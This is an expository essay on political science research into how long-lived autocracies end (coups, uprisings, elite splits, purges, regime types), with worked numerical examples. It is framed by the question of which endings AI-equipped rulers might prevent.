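# How Entrenched Autocracies Have Ended, and Which Endings AI Could Prevent

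## What counts as the end of an autocracy, and how often it happens

An autocracy is a government whose leaders gained power, or keep it, by means other than reasonably fair and competitive elections. Monarchies, military juntas, one-party states and personal dictatorships are all autocracies. Many last only a few years, but others outlive their founders by decades. As a working convention, an autocracy is considered entrenched if it has lasted at least 20 years.

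Political scientists have recorded autocracies ending through military coups, popular uprisings, election defeats that ruling parties accepted, insurgents capturing the capital, foreign invasions, and insiders rewriting the rules. Most of these endings depended on someone whose cooperation the ruler needed, such as a general, a policeman or a party official. Artificial intelligence (AI) may come to do part of what those people do, so the historical record can now help identify which endings a ruler equipped with AI could prevent. The record needs careful reading because scholars have counted different things as the end of an autocracy.

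### Rulers, regimes and democracy

In 1981 Islamist extremists assassinated Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, hoping to bring down his secular regime. Hosni Mubarak, a military officer and ruling-party official, quickly replaced him. Mubarak came from the inner circle, the small group whose support a ruler needs to stay in office, and that group went on governing by the same rules, so the regime survived until 2011. Iran's regime did end in 1979, when protests drove out the Shah and clerics built a government with different people and rules, but the new government was not a democracy either. In Tunisia in 2011, the ruler, Zine Ben Ali, fled after weeks of protest, and the officers and civilians who had supported him cooperated in a move towards democracy.

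In *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) use these three cases to separate events that earlier research had often treated as the same. Their unit of analysis is the regime, meaning the formal and informal rules that decide which group leaders come from and who influences policy. A breakdown is the end of a regime, whether democracy, another autocracy or no effective government follows.

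Iran shows why the definition matters. Reza Shah Pahlavi founded a monarchy in 1925 and his son inherited it, so two rulers belonged to one regime. After 1979 the new authorities arrested most of the Shah's senior officials who were still in the country, and clergy and Revolutionary Guard commanders took over decision-making. Ruhollah Khomeini and then Ali Khamenei served as Supreme Leader under rules that were still essentially unchanged when Geddes and colleagues wrote. From Reza Shah to Khamenei, Iran had four rulers and two regimes, but no transition to democracy.

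These counts differ widely. Geddes and colleagues found that about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies between 1946 and 2010 also ended the regime. More than half of those breakdowns led straight to another autocracy, so fewer than a quarter of leadership changes brought democracy.

Estimates of how long autocracies last vary in the same way. The median regime in the dataset lasted 14 years. Many researchers have instead measured the spell, the unbroken run of years in which a country is not a democracy, often with the Polity scores, which rate countries from −10 (most autocratic) to 10 (most democratic). Geddes and colleagues calculate that the median spell lasts 28 years if a spell ends only when a country reaches a score of 7. Another dataset, by Cheibub, Gandhi and Vreeland, sorts countries into democracies and dictatorships and gives 23 years. Spells last longer than regimes because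 one spell can contain several regimes. When Idi Amin overthrew Milton Obote in Uganda in 1971, power passed from a party to soldiers and to a different ethnic coalition, but the Polity scores hardly moved, so a researcher relying on them would record no ending. Most of the omitted breakdowns happened in poorer countries under soldiers or strongmen, and this omission is one source of the dispute over whether economic crises bring autocracies down.

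### How the 280 regimes were coded

The dataset contains 280 autocratic regimes in countries with more than one million inhabitants, with 4,587 yearly observations. It counts a regime as beginning when someone takes executive power undemocratically, when an elected government restricts later competition (by arresting opposition politicians, for instance), or when the military allows elections but bars a popular party or dictates policy in important areas. The same leadership group and basic rules must then persist into the following years. The dataset puts years of foreign occupation, provisional government during a transition to democracy, and no central government in separate categories, so that not every undemocratic year counts as autocratic.

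A regime can end when someone from outside the incumbent's camp wins a competitive election and takes office. The end date is election day, but a victory that the incumbent refuses to honour does not count. A regime can also end when a coup, uprising, rebellion or invasion removes the government and one with different rules replaces it. The end date is then the day the leader dies, flees, resigns or is taken into custody, or the day insurgents take the capital. Finally, the ruling group can end its own regime by changing the rules so much that a different set of people can lead or make major policy.

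For each breakdown, the coders recorded which of six routes brought the regime down: election loss, coup, popular uprising, insurgency, foreign invasion or rule change by insiders. They also graded the number of deaths, from none to more than a thousand.

Coups are the hardest events for such a scheme to classify, because replacing one general with another may change the regime completely or hardly at all. Geddes and colleagues record only a leadership change if the new leader comes from the same inner circle. They record a breakdown if the leadership group changes too, for example when officers of one ethnic group displace those of another in a country where politics is organised around ethnicity. Current or former military officers governed Bolivia from 1964 to 1979, so a researcher who classified regimes by the leader's profession would count one long military regime. Geddes and colleagues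 count three: General Barrientos's alliance of populist officers and civilian groups, a junta of senior commanders from 1969, and the personal rule of Hugo Banzer, a former colonel, from 1971.

Codings of this kind rest on judgement, as Geddes and colleagues acknowledge. Their coders answered factual questions, such as how the regime fell and how many people died, and the researchers decided what the answers meant. The alternative is a simple rule that anyone can replicate, but such a rule leads to the Bolivian mistake.

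The data record each breakdown separately from what followed it, so they can also be used to compare how often different endings lead to democracy. Fewer than one in five coerced breakdowns (coups, uprisings, insurgencies and invasions) produced a democracy, compared with nearly three-quarters of uncoerced ones (elections and rule changes by insiders). More than 80% of breakdowns were coerced in personalist regimes, where one person controls policy and appointments without an effective check from party or army. The share was more than 60% in dominant-party regimes, where a ruling party controls policy, appointments and the security forces. Only military regimes, run by officers who can constrain their leader, ended more often without coercion than with it. Over the whole period, they were also the only type more likely to give way to democracy than to another autocracy.

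The contrast is striking, but Geddes and colleagues did not control for the society or the kind of regime, and both could influence how a regime falls as well as what replaces it. For example, a strongman who has hollowed out the army and the parties may be removable only by force and may leave behind nothing on which to build a democracy. The odds of democracy have also improved over time. After 1990, about two in three dominant-party breakdowns and about half of personalist ones led to democracy.

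### Why the counts of routes disagree

Svolik (2012), in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, counted 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power by non-constitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and could establish how 303 of them lost it. Regime insiders removed 205, or 68%. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed the remaining 16. Removal by insiders is still the most common exit by a wide margin when Svolik excludes rulers who lasted less than a year.

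These numbers are a large part of why scholars think a dictator should fear colleagues more than crowds, but they cover the removal of rulers, not the end of regimes. Svolik counts every forced removal by an insider as a coup, even if no soldier took part. One example is Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, after which the Soviet regime lasted another 27 years. Under the rules of Geddes and colleagues, that was a leadership change within a regime, as was Ben Ali's own seizure of the Tunisian presidency in 1987. Svolik also leaves out natural deaths, elections, votes by a ruling body and hereditary successions, reasoning that an exit by agreement reveals little about conflict. This suits a study of conflict among elites, but it omits one of the main ways regimes end peacefully. When a ruling party loses an election and leaves, the case is included in the 303 only if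 public pressure forced the ruler out.

*Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Knutsen, Djuve and Wig, 2020) has the longest record, covering more than 2,000 regimes in 197 states, colonies and semi-independent territories between 1789 and 2016. In its data, regimes end most often through coups and changes guided by the incumbent. An earlier version, a 2018 working paper by Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, sorts endings into 14 kinds. The most common is "other guided transformation", a type of incumbent-guided change that includes moves from monarchy to republic, mergers of monarchies, new rules of succession and colonial transfers to self-rule. Military coups are almost as common, and when palace coups and coups by party members are added, coups are the most common ending.

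Much of the guided change in this dataset did not involve the fall of a dictator, because the dataset includes democracies and colonies and sets a low bar for what counts as a new regime. For example, if a country already holds contested elections, extending the vote from men to all adults ends one regime and starts another. In the years and countries that both datasets cover, Geddes and colleagues count 280 autocratic regimes and 207 democratic periods, while Djuve and colleagues count 925 regimes.

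Geddes and colleagues again treat Iran as a single monarchy, from 1925 to 1979, but Djuve and colleagues divide it at the Anglo-Soviet intervention of 1941 and at the 1953 coup, which removed Mohammad Mosaddeq's government with help from the CIA. They argue that the system before the coup differed from the personal monarchy after it because the prime minister had real power. They also count the ten weeks between the Shah's flight and the declaration of the Islamic Republic as a separate regime. Geddes and colleagues had considered the Mosaddeq period too, but kept the monarchy whole because, in their view, the Shah could still choose governments and open or close the political system at will. The two groups agree on the facts but disagree about how much the rules must change before a new regime begins. Djuve and colleagues' lower threshold produces more breakdowns, shorter-lived regimes and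 more endings in which the incumbent kept control throughout.

A further difficulty for every count that assigns one route to each ending is that routes overlap. A mass revolt may last for weeks before the army removes the president, and a coder must then decide whether the crowd or the army mattered more. Djuve and colleagues record both and name a principal cause, but their ranking uses only the principal cause. The shares for "coup" and "uprising" are therefore less precise than their decimal places make them look, and they are least certain for cases in which soldiers abandoned a ruler under popular pressure.

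The coding by Geddes and colleagues best fits the question of how an autocratic regime ends, because it excludes both leadership reshuffles and reforms of democracies. Svolik's count is a better guide to the threats a ruler personally faces. The long record is most useful for showing that the mix of routes changes over time. Regime-ending coups were frequent in the 1840s and 1850s, again in the 1930s, and most of all in the 1960s and 1970s, and have since declined steeply. Uprisings peaked around 1848 and in the 1920s, and nearly returned to those levels in the decade before 2016. A ranking of routes based on the Cold War would therefore have been a poor guide to 2011.

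The three counts stop in 2008, 2010 and 2016, and newer data extend them only in part. The *Political Regimes of the World Dataset, v.3.0*, classifies countries every year from 1800 to 2024, with separate categories for military, party-based and personalist rule. A change of category from one year to the next can show that a regime fell, but not how, and it misses cases where one junta replaces another. The data on coups are more complete. Powell and Thyne's dataset, as cited in the dissertation *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, lists 245 removals by coup from 1950 to 2024. The Center for Systemic Peace, which produces the Polity scores, lost its funding for them in February 2020 and has delayed further updates.

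### The failure rate, and what age does to it

We can compare regimes that began at different times by their failure rate, which is the probability that a regime in power at the start of a year ends during that year. Statisticians call this the hazard. If the rate is *h* and stays constant, the share of regimes still in power after *t* years is (1 − *h*)^*t*, and half have ended after ln(0.5) / ln(1 − *h*) years.

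If 100 regimes fail at a rate of 2% a year, two fall in the first year, 2% of the remaining 98 fall in the second, and half have fallen after about 34 years. At 13% a year, 13 fall in the first year, about 11 fall in the second, and half have fallen after about five years.

| Failure rate per year | Half have gone after | Still standing after 20 years | Still standing after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
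| 2% | 34 years | 67% | 36% |
| 5% | 13.5 years | 36% | 8% |
| 13% | 5 years | 6% | 0.1% |

The top and bottom rows are close to real cases. Geddes and colleagues estimate that about 2% of monarchies and about 13% of military regimes fail each year. Their rulers lose office more often, at about 5% a year for monarchs and 16% to 20% for military rulers, not counting natural deaths and foreign invasions. In personalist regimes, the ruler and the regime face roughly the same risk. Dominant-party regimes resemble monarchies, but their rulers fall a little more often and the gap between the ruler's risk and the regime's is even wider.

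For some regime types, the authors describe a pattern but give no rate in their text, so median durations can be used to estimate one. The median for dominant-party regimes and monarchies is about 23 years, roughly the same as for a spell in the data of Cheibub and colleagues. A constant rate of 3% a year would produce that median. The median for military and personalist regimes is eight years, which corresponds to about 8% a year.

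The middle row is close to the average for all autocracies. Of the 280 regimes, 54 were still in power in 2010, so 226 had broken down over 4,587 yearly observations, or just under 5% a year. At a constant rate, that implies a median life of about 14 years, which matches the median Geddes and colleagues report. The match shows that the figures are consistent, but it is only a rough check because the rate averages over very different kinds of regime.

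A constant rate does not account for a regime's age. In a mixed population of regimes, the observed failure rate will fall as they get older, for two possible reasons. Regimes may consolidate as rulers learn whom to trust, buy off or remove rivals, and build parties and police forces. Or the regimes themselves may not change, and the rate falls because the weak ones fail first, leaving the stronger ones.

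This second kind of selection can produce a steep decline in the failure rate on its own. Suppose that 50 fragile regimes each have a constant 13% chance of failing each year, and 50 sturdy ones have a constant 2% chance. In the first year, the combined failure rate is 7.5%. After ten years, about 12 fragile regimes and 41 sturdy ones remain, and the rate is 4.6%. After 20 years, about 3 fragile regimes and 33 sturdy ones remain, and the rate is 2.9%. The combined rate has fallen by more than half, although no regime has become safer.

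Both accounts have some support. Levitsky and Way (2022) point to a difference present from the start. They find that autocracies born of violent social revolution are extraordinarily durable. Soviet communism lasted 74 years, the regime of Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party lasted 85 by their count, and the regimes in China, Cuba and Vietnam were still in power when they wrote. Svolik describes something closer to consolidation. A ruler who takes a little more power on several occasions, without provoking allies to rebel, may eventually hold too much for them to resist. But this account is about rulers, whose personal hold on power can end when they die, while a regime's strength may outlast them.

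Standard statistical models do not show which explanation is right. Djuve and colleagues, for example, let the risk of breakdown vary with the number of years since the last regime change, and with the square and cube of that number. These terms describe how the risk declines, but both explanations predict the same pattern of decline. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need to measure how strong regimes were at the start, then check whether those that started out alike still grow safer with age. Dividing the sample by regime type helps somewhat, but juntas also differ from one another.

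Selection must explain much of why entrenched autocracies last, because types of autocracy differ so much in how long they survive. At the rates in the table, two-thirds of monarchies would reach their twentieth year, compared with one in sixteen military regimes. Regimes that pass the 20-year mark are therefore disproportionately monarchies and ruling-party regimes, and how the typical autocracy fell is an uncertain guide to how these will. Whatever protects the longer-lasting types was probably there well before year 20.

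The two explanations also imply different outcomes if a new instrument of control, such as AI, kept a fragile regime in power through its dangerous early years. If regimes grow stronger with age, this one would come out sturdier and might no longer need the instrument. If older regimes are sturdier only because the fragile ones have already fallen, it would be as fragile at 20 years as it was at two, and as likely to fall as before once the instrument failed. The second explanation, selection, seems better supported, so the outcome it implies deserves more weight, but the first outcome remains possible.

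Regime breakdowns cluster in time, so a low failure rate can mislead readers who treat each regime and each year as independent. Djuve and colleagues find that between 1% and 5% of the world's regimes broke down in any given year between 1880 and the First World War, but about 20% did in 1848, and nearly as many in the years directly after each world war. Entrenched regimes can also fall in clusters. Sixteen countries had communist governments in 1988, most of them more than 20 years old. Even at a failure rate of 5% a year, about three of the sixteen would be expected to fall over the next four years. By the count of Geddes and colleagues, only five of the old regimes survived the crisis.

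## The view that autocracies fall to their own inner circle

Many political scientists think that an autocrat has most to fear from the people who help run the country. Unlike ordinary opponents, the ministers, generals and security chiefs of the inner circle command armed men, have access to the ruler, and learn early what the ruler intends. In Svolik's count, insiders carried out about two-thirds of the forced removals of rulers, although many of the regimes survived. The theory behind this view explains why allies would turn on a ruler who has made them rich, and why they often act too late.

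### A bargain that no court can enforce

Most dictators do not control enough soldiers, money or local influence to govern alone. *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* (Boix and Svolik, 2009) describes this problem with two quantities, the share of a country's total power that the ruler personally controls and the share needed to stay in office. If the ruler controls 30% and needs 60%, allies must supply the other 30%. In return, the ruler promises them revenue, appointments or a say in policy. No court can enforce that promise, because a court strong enough to do so would limit the power that the ruler and the allies want to keep to themselves. If the ruler breaks the promise, the allies can only respond by rebelling in favour of someone else.

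Svolik's *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (2009) models how such a bargain decays. The ruler can use the position to gain power at the allies' expense, for example by giving a garrison to a loyal officer or moving money into a fund that only the ruler controls. The allies cannot always tell these moves from routine decisions. They can threaten a coup to deter the ruler, but a coup may fail, and every power grab that goes unpunished makes the next coup more likely to fail.

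Suppose the allies keep benefits worth 6 if they accept a power grab, while a coup is worth 20 to them if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. If the coup succeeds with probability *p*, it is worth 20*p* on average. They rebel only if 20*p* is more than 6, which requires a chance of success above 30%. A ruler who pushes the chance below that is safe from them, even if they know what happened and hate it. If failed plotters were punished, so that failure was worth −10 instead of nothing, they would need a chance above 53%.

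In the same example, imperfect information can lead the allies to tolerate a grab or to overthrow an honest ruler. Suppose their share was worth 12 before the grab and 6 after it, and a coup would succeed half the time, which makes it worth 10. If they could see everything, they would stay loyal to an honest ruler, because 12 is more than 10, and overthrow a grasping one, because 6 is less than 10. If they only suspect a grab, with probability *q*, loyalty is worth 12 − 6*q* on average, and they rebel when *q* is above one-third. A ruler who keeps suspicion below one-third can therefore grab power without provoking a coup, while a ruler who has done nothing wrong may be overthrown because an innocent appointment looked bad. If the grab succeeds and cuts the chance of a successful coup to 25%, a coup is worth only 5. The ruler can then openly reduce the allies' share from 6 to a little over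 5, which weakens them further.

Svolik calls a dictatorship contested while the ruler's allies can still credibly threaten to remove the ruler, and established once they cannot. In Boix and Svolik's terms, if governing requires 60%, a ruler is established after gaining personal control of more than 40%. The ruler still needs some allies, but everyone else combined can no longer form a government.

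Outsiders cannot easily tell which kind of dictatorship a country has. A contested ruler who keeps the bargain with allies and an established ruler with nothing to fear from them may both go decades without a coup, so a long period without one is poor evidence that insiders do not matter. The theory is also hard to test, because it is consistent with both coups and their absence. It does imply that the danger from allies should fall as a ruler accumulates power, but selection could produce the same decline, as it can for regimes, because the most vulnerable rulers are removed early.

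### Why allies hesitate

Allies who would all gain from a rebellion may still fail to start one. In Boix and Svolik's model, a rebellion succeeds only if more than a certain proportion of the allies join. Allies face punishment if they join a rebellion that fails, and get nothing if they stay loyal to a ruler who falls. If they all knew exactly what the challenger was offering, they could all rebel or all stay loyal, depending only on what they expected the others to do. Boix and Svolik avoid this by assuming that each ally hears of the offer separately and slightly inaccurately, as might happen where such conversations have to be secret.

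That assumption makes it possible to calculate when an ally will rebel. Let *b* be what a loyal ally receives, *r* the punishment for a failed rebellion, and *m* the proportion of allies who must join for a rebellion to succeed. An undecided ally cannot tell how many of the others are keener to rebel, and so treats every level of participation as equally likely. The rebellion then fails with probability *m*. Loyalty is worth *mb*, and rebellion is worth the challenger's offer minus *mr*, so the ally rebels if the offer exceeds *m*(*b* + *r*). With benefits of 6 and a punishment of 10, the challenger must offer more than 8 if half the allies have to join, and more than 12 if three-quarters do. A ruler can therefore become safer by giving allies more, punishing failed rebels more harshly, or arranging the regime so that a rebellion needs more of the allies to join.

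Expectations matter in the same way once troops are on the streets. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, a review of Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, explains that plotters win by convincing other soldiers that almost the whole military already supports them and that any resistance is minor. This is why plotters have so often headed for the main radio station.

### Making the promise believable

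Boix and Svolik argue that a politburo that meets every week can restrain a ruler, even though it commands no troops, because it gives the ruler's allies information. Members hear about appointments and revenue, and they notice when the ruler ignores a vote or stops calling meetings. In the example above, an honest ruler could bring the allies' suspicion down towards zero, but one who was grabbing power would push it past one-third while a coup still had a fair chance of succeeding. Regular meetings should therefore prevent both mistaken coups and unnoticed power grabs.

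The effect disappears if the allies lose the ability to rebel, and Boix and Svolik expect a ruler who has become much stronger than the allies to abandon the institutions. They find that whether dictatorships had legislatures varied, as predicted, with two indicators of the balance of power: dependence on a narrow range of exports and the end of the Cold War. They also find that leaders with such institutions lasted longer and were less vulnerable to economic downturns. They trace the argument through the history of the Soviet Politburo and Mexico's ruling party. The indicators are rough, because oil or copper money may well strengthen a ruler against colleagues but also affects a country in many other ways.

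Magaloni (2008), in *Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule*, starts from a different problem, which is that a ruler can't secure allies' loyalty by paying them off on the spot. An ally who stays loyal and builds no independent following is harmless, so the ruler has no reason to reward that ally. An ally who builds a following, by cultivating army units or arming supporters, may become strong enough to prefer seizing the state to any bribe. Allies can also see that loyalty earns nothing, which gives them a reason to start plotting.

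Magaloni's solution is for the ruler to give a party control over careers. If the party decides who becomes a governor, judge or minister, and each post is better than the last, an ambitious official has a reason to wait for promotion, as long as they expect the party to last. Suppose an official has an even chance of a career that pays 3 next year and 5% more each year after that. If the official values a payment 10% less for each year of waiting, that chance is worth about 25 today. If they think the party has only three years left, it is worth less than 4. A coup worth 10 would therefore tempt the official only if they expected the party to fall soon, so officials' confidence in the party helps keep it in power.

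But parties are too common to explain much on their own. Meng's *Constraining Dictatorship* (2020) reports that autocratic leaders had a ruling party 87% of the time between 1946 and 2008, and a legislature 85% of the time. Tanzania and Guinea both became single-party states after independence, with regular elections and a working assembly. Tanzania's presidents came to face term limits and a written order of succession, and they rarely changed their vice-president. In Guinea, Ahmed Sékou Touré left the posts of prime minister and defence minister vacant for more than half of his time in office, and his defence ministers lasted less than three years on average. Soldiers abolished Guinea's party, assembly and constitution soon after he died in 1984, while Tanzania's ruling party was still in power when Meng wrote.

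Meng concludes that an institution restrains a ruler only if it gives real resources to a particular rival. A defence minister who stays in the job builds a following, and everyone can see whom to rally around if the ruler breaks a promise. The promise is believable because the ruler has given someone the power to enforce it. The political scientist Jack Paine calls this strengthening of a rival the threat-enhancing effect of power-sharing, and treats it as a risk that rulers weigh before they agree to it. Meng's comparison of two countries cannot rule out that other differences between them explain the result, but it shows why counting parties and parliaments is a poor way to measure how constrained a ruler is.

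### Elite splits

In *Transitions from Authoritarian Rule* (1986), Guillermo O'Donnell and Philippe Schmitter made a similar argument about democratisation. They argued that every transition results, directly or indirectly, from an important division inside the regime, typically between hard-liners, who want to go on repressing, and soft-liners, who think the regime will eventually need some kind of electoral approval. The soft-liners permit a little more criticism or organisation, opponents use the opening, and it becomes harder for the regime to reverse course.

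The words "directly or indirectly" make this claim hard to refute. Ruling groups often split because of outside pressure, such as a debt crisis or mass protests, and in those cases the split may be only the last in a series of causes. Hindsight is also a problem, because historians look for splits in regimes that fell, but surviving regimes have had them too. China's leaders disagreed bitterly about the Tiananmen protests of 1989, but the hard-liners won and the party stayed in power. A split may be close to necessary for a negotiated transition, but it is far from sufficient.

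### Coups from the top and coups from below

A coup is an illegal attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the sitting ruler. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) counts 477 military coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2017, of which 229 (48%) succeeded. It treats a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for ten days, while the standard dataset by Powell and Thyne requires seven. The five other datasets it uses for comparison give success rates between 40% and 51%.

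The success rate of past coups doesn't show that a typical autocrat would have an even chance of surviving one tomorrow. *When Coups Win*, a recent working paper by Capozza, points out that plotters choose when to move. They risk hanging if they fail, so they wait until the odds justify the risk, and coups with poor odds mostly never happen. On this argument, the success rate reflects the plotters' trade-off between risk and reward, which would explain why it has barely changed while attempts have become much rarer. In the example with the 30% threshold, an observer would never see a coup with a 10% chance of success, however many officers wanted one.

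Albrecht and colleagues' main contribution is to separate coups by who leads them. Elite officers are political insiders, such as defence ministers, chiefs of staff and members of a ruling junta. All others are combat officers, mostly men of middle or lower rank for whom the army is a job rather than a share in government. The distinction does not depend on rank alone. Colonel Gamal Abdel Nasser led the coup that ended Egypt's monarchy in 1952. Albrecht and colleagues class it as a combat officers' coup, even though a general took part, because its leaders were outside the political elite. They class Nasser's removal of that general in 1954 as an elite coup because Nasser, though still a colonel, sat on the junta.

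They find that coups from the top are much more likely to succeed than coups from below. Senior insiders can issue orders through normal channels and reach the ruler without a fight. But these coups tend to rearrange the ruling coalition and preserve the autocracy, and they rarely lead to democracy. Successful coups from below can bring down the regime, after which the officers may found a new autocracy or open up the political system.

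Combat officers led 286 of the 477 coup attempts, or 60%, which complicates the inner-circle view. These officers were armed and worked for the state, but they did not share power with the ruler, so Svolik's account of a broken bargain among partners does not obviously apply to them. The theory best fits coups from the top, which are the least likely to end the regime.

### How rulers protect themselves

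Rulers can make coups harder by moving commanders before they build a following, dismissing officers who become popular, watching the barracks, and promoting relatives or members of their own ethnic group. Magaloni correctly objects that moving and dismissing people does nothing to reduce their wish to plot, but a ruler can deter a coup without reducing that wish. In the example, the allies' resentment made no difference once the chance of success fell below 30%.

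The best-studied method is to build rival armed forces, such as a presidential guard or militarised police outside the army's command. De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, used new data on security forces in many countries and 16 case studies, and found that coups against rulers with such forces are less likely to succeed. Rival forces work mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist the plotters, and much less by making it harder for different forces to coordinate. But rulers with rival forces did not face fewer attempts, and creating a new force raised the odds of an attempt in the following year. In *6+1 Questions* (2021), a summary of her book on the subject, De Bruin attributes the increase to resentment within the army, and adds that rival forces make a coup attempt more likely to escalate into civil war.

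Whether a new guard makes a ruler safer depends on how much it lowers the success rate of coups and how many more attempts it provokes. Suppose a ruler faces a 10% chance of a coup attempt each year, and half of attempts succeed, for a 5% yearly risk of losing power. A new guard cuts the success rate to 30%. If the chance of an attempt stays at 10%, the risk drops to 3%. If resentment raises it to 20% in the first year, the risk that year is 6%, and the ruler would have been safer without the guard. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État* describes De Bruin's comparison of four rulers who took this risk. Kwame Nkrumah in Ghana and Modibo Keïta in Mali fell to their armies within a few years, while Siaka Stevens in Sierra Leone and Fidel Castro in Cuba remained in power.

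Purges carry a similar danger, because the officers can strike before the purge takes effect. In Uganda, Obote had tried to weaken Amin before Amin overthrew him in 1971. In 1999, Pakistan's elected prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed his army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was out of the country. Musharraf's supporters refused to obey the replacement and arrested Sharif within 17 hours.

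*Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* (Sudduth, 2016) uses cases like these to argue against the common idea that rulers purge when they most fear a coup. In its model, a coup by the elite would succeed with probability *p*₁ now and *p*₂ next period. A purge of size *c* cuts the future chance to *p*₂/(1 + *c*) but leaves the present one unchanged, because dismissed officers keep their connections for a while. The elite tolerate a purge as long as their future chance stays at least as high as their present one, which allows any purge up to *c* = *p*₂/*p*₁ − 1. If their chance is 20% now and would rise to 50% next period without a purge, the ruler can purge until the future chance is also 20%. If their chance is 50% in both periods, even a small purge provokes a coup.

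So the safest time to purge is when the elite are temporarily weak, and Sudduth argues that this is often just after a successful coup, when few officers want to attempt another. The new ruler can then dismiss the people who carried out the coup. Her data on military purges by 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries from 1969 to 2003 support her argument. A November 2025 article, *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups*, examines how a failed coup affects a ruler's ability to build rival forces.

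Sudduth also disputes Svolik's assumption that rulers need secrecy. Saddam Hussein had the names of suspected officers read out in front of their colleagues, and Kim Jong-un dismissed his uncle, Chang Song-Thaek, before a party meeting. A public purge can help the ruler by warning waverers not to back the losing side. The disagreement is limited, because a ruler may need secrecy to divert money or gain control of a garrison while the allies are strong, but may not need it once they are weak. In both models the allies compare a coup now with a worse position later. But if Sudduth is right about purges, better information would not be enough to save the allies, because they already know what is happening and have decided to wait.

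### The dilemma of the strong guard

A force strong enough to defeat a coup is also strong enough to carry one out, and Haiti's Presidential Guard did both within a year. In September 1988, its soldiers overthrew General Henri Namphy and installed General Prosper Avril. In April 1989, according to the data appendix to *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators*, four officers kidnapped Avril and drove him to the airport to deport him. Guardsmen rescued him and took him back to the palace.

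How dangerous a guard is depends on more than firepower. Capozza's model also includes command and closeness to the ruler, and a guard is always close. Capozza notes that success rates are highest for the actors with the least firepower. In the earlier example, if an army coup would succeed half the time and a strong guard cuts that to 20%, the army is no longer a threat. But the guard's own coup might succeed 60% of the time and be worth 12, so the ruler must give the guard more than 12 to keep it loyal, whereas 6 was enough for allies who could not win.

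A ruler can keep the guard small, but then it may not stop the army. The Duvaliers, who ruled Haiti from 1957 to 1986, weakened the army instead. A 1977 US embassy assessment, quoted in the same appendix, described the regular units as too fragmented, too badly equipped and too badly trained to fight, while the president personally commanded the special units. When three coast guard ships shelled the palace in April 1970, nobody on land joined them, and the crews sailed to the American base at Guantánamo. But the weakened army would also have been of little use in a war.

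Recruiting guards from the ruler's own ethnic group or family seems a better answer, though it may protect the regime better than it protects the ruler. Such guards expect to lose everything if outsiders take over, so recruiting them works against outsiders, but it does much less to stop a fellow member who could take the ruler's place and keep them in their jobs. In Syria in 1970, Hafez al-Assad, the defence minister, removed Salah Jadid, the country's effective leader. Both were Alawites, members of the religious minority from which the regime drew many of its officers, and the regime carried on under Assad and then his son.

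### When the ruler goes and the regime stays

The main objection to the inner-circle view is that it explains how rulers fall but explains little about how autocracies end. The appendix to *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* applies the regime definitions of Geddes and colleagues to successful coups in autocracies between 1970 and 2006. Of the 78 coups, 40 replaced the leader but left the regime in place, and 38 ended the regime. Treating a ruler's removal by insiders as the fall of an autocracy is therefore wrong about half the time, even when the removal was a coup.

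The objection is a good one, but a change of leader can still matter to the regime. Paraguay's 1989 coup is listed as a reshuffle because one general replaced another and the ruling Colorado Party stayed in office. Yet it ended Alfredo Stroessner's 35-year rule, and the new president soon allowed competitive elections and then a new constitution. The coders classify a coup by what it changed at the time and deliberately ignore a coup leader's promise of elections, since nobody can know then whether they will take place.

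A reshuffle may also leave the new ruler vulnerable to another one. Bolivia had two in 1978, and the officers who took over in Argentina in 1966 replaced their own president in 1970 and again in 1971. In *The Rise Predicts the Fall*, Sudduth and Bell (2018) estimate that leaders who overthrew a whole regime were three to five times less likely to be forced out than those who came to power irregularly within an existing one. They argue that overthrowing a regime proves a leader has strong and loyal supporters, whereas taking power within one mostly shows that the regime is divided. The advantage fades as old alliances shift, and it gives little protection against assassination.

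Some of the 38 regime-ending coups on the list overthrew very old regimes. In 1974 a committee of mostly junior officers and enlisted men deposed Haile Selassie, who had been emperor of Ethiopia since 1930. The same year, a movement of captains and majors ended a Portuguese dictatorship that dated from 1926. In 1980 Master Sergeant Samuel Doe and a small group of soldiers killed Liberia's president and ended a century of rule by the True Whig Party. These are a few conspicuous cases and not a sample, but in all three the regime fell to soldiers several ranks below the ruler's partners in power. Each regime relied on such soldiers every day but had never given them a share of power.

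## The view that the type of regime decides how long it lasts

O'Donnell and Schmitter traced every transition to a division inside the regime, but divided regimes often survive. The idea that splits begin transitions came largely from Latin America, where most of the falling regimes were military. Michael Bratton and Nicolas van de Walle studied 42 African countries and found that the pressure more often came from below. In *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?*, Geddes (1999) argued that whether a split ends a regime depends on who is ruling. Officers, party officials and a strongman's followers want different things, she explained, so a split that leads an army to give up power may leave a ruling party in place.

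### Why officers leave and party officials stay

According to the research Geddes draws on, most professional officers care more about the army's survival and effectiveness than about who governs. They want discipline, a good budget and promotions free of political interference, and they most fear one part of the army fighting another. Each faction therefore wants to stay with the rest of the army, whether in government or out of it. Game theorists call this a Battle of the Sexes, after a couple who disagree about whether to see a film or an opera but would rather go to either together than go alone.

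Geddes illustrates the officers' choice with invented payoffs for an army in which most officers would rather be in the barracks than govern, and a minority would like to govern.

| | Minority in government | Minority in barracks |
|---|---|---|
| **Majority in government** | majority 4, minority 5 | majority 0, minority −10 |
| **Majority in barracks** | majority 3, minority −20 | majority 5, minority 4 |

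If both factions are in government, or both in barracks, neither gains by moving alone. The army can therefore stay in either position until officers change their minds about what the others will do. If the army is governing, these payoffs make the majority better off leaving once it sees more than about a 17% chance that the minority will leave. The minority, which enjoys office, is better off leaving only if it sees more than a 38% chance that the majority will. The exact thresholds mean little, but they show how a junta can collapse quickly, since each group of officers that seems ready to leave makes leaving safer for the rest.

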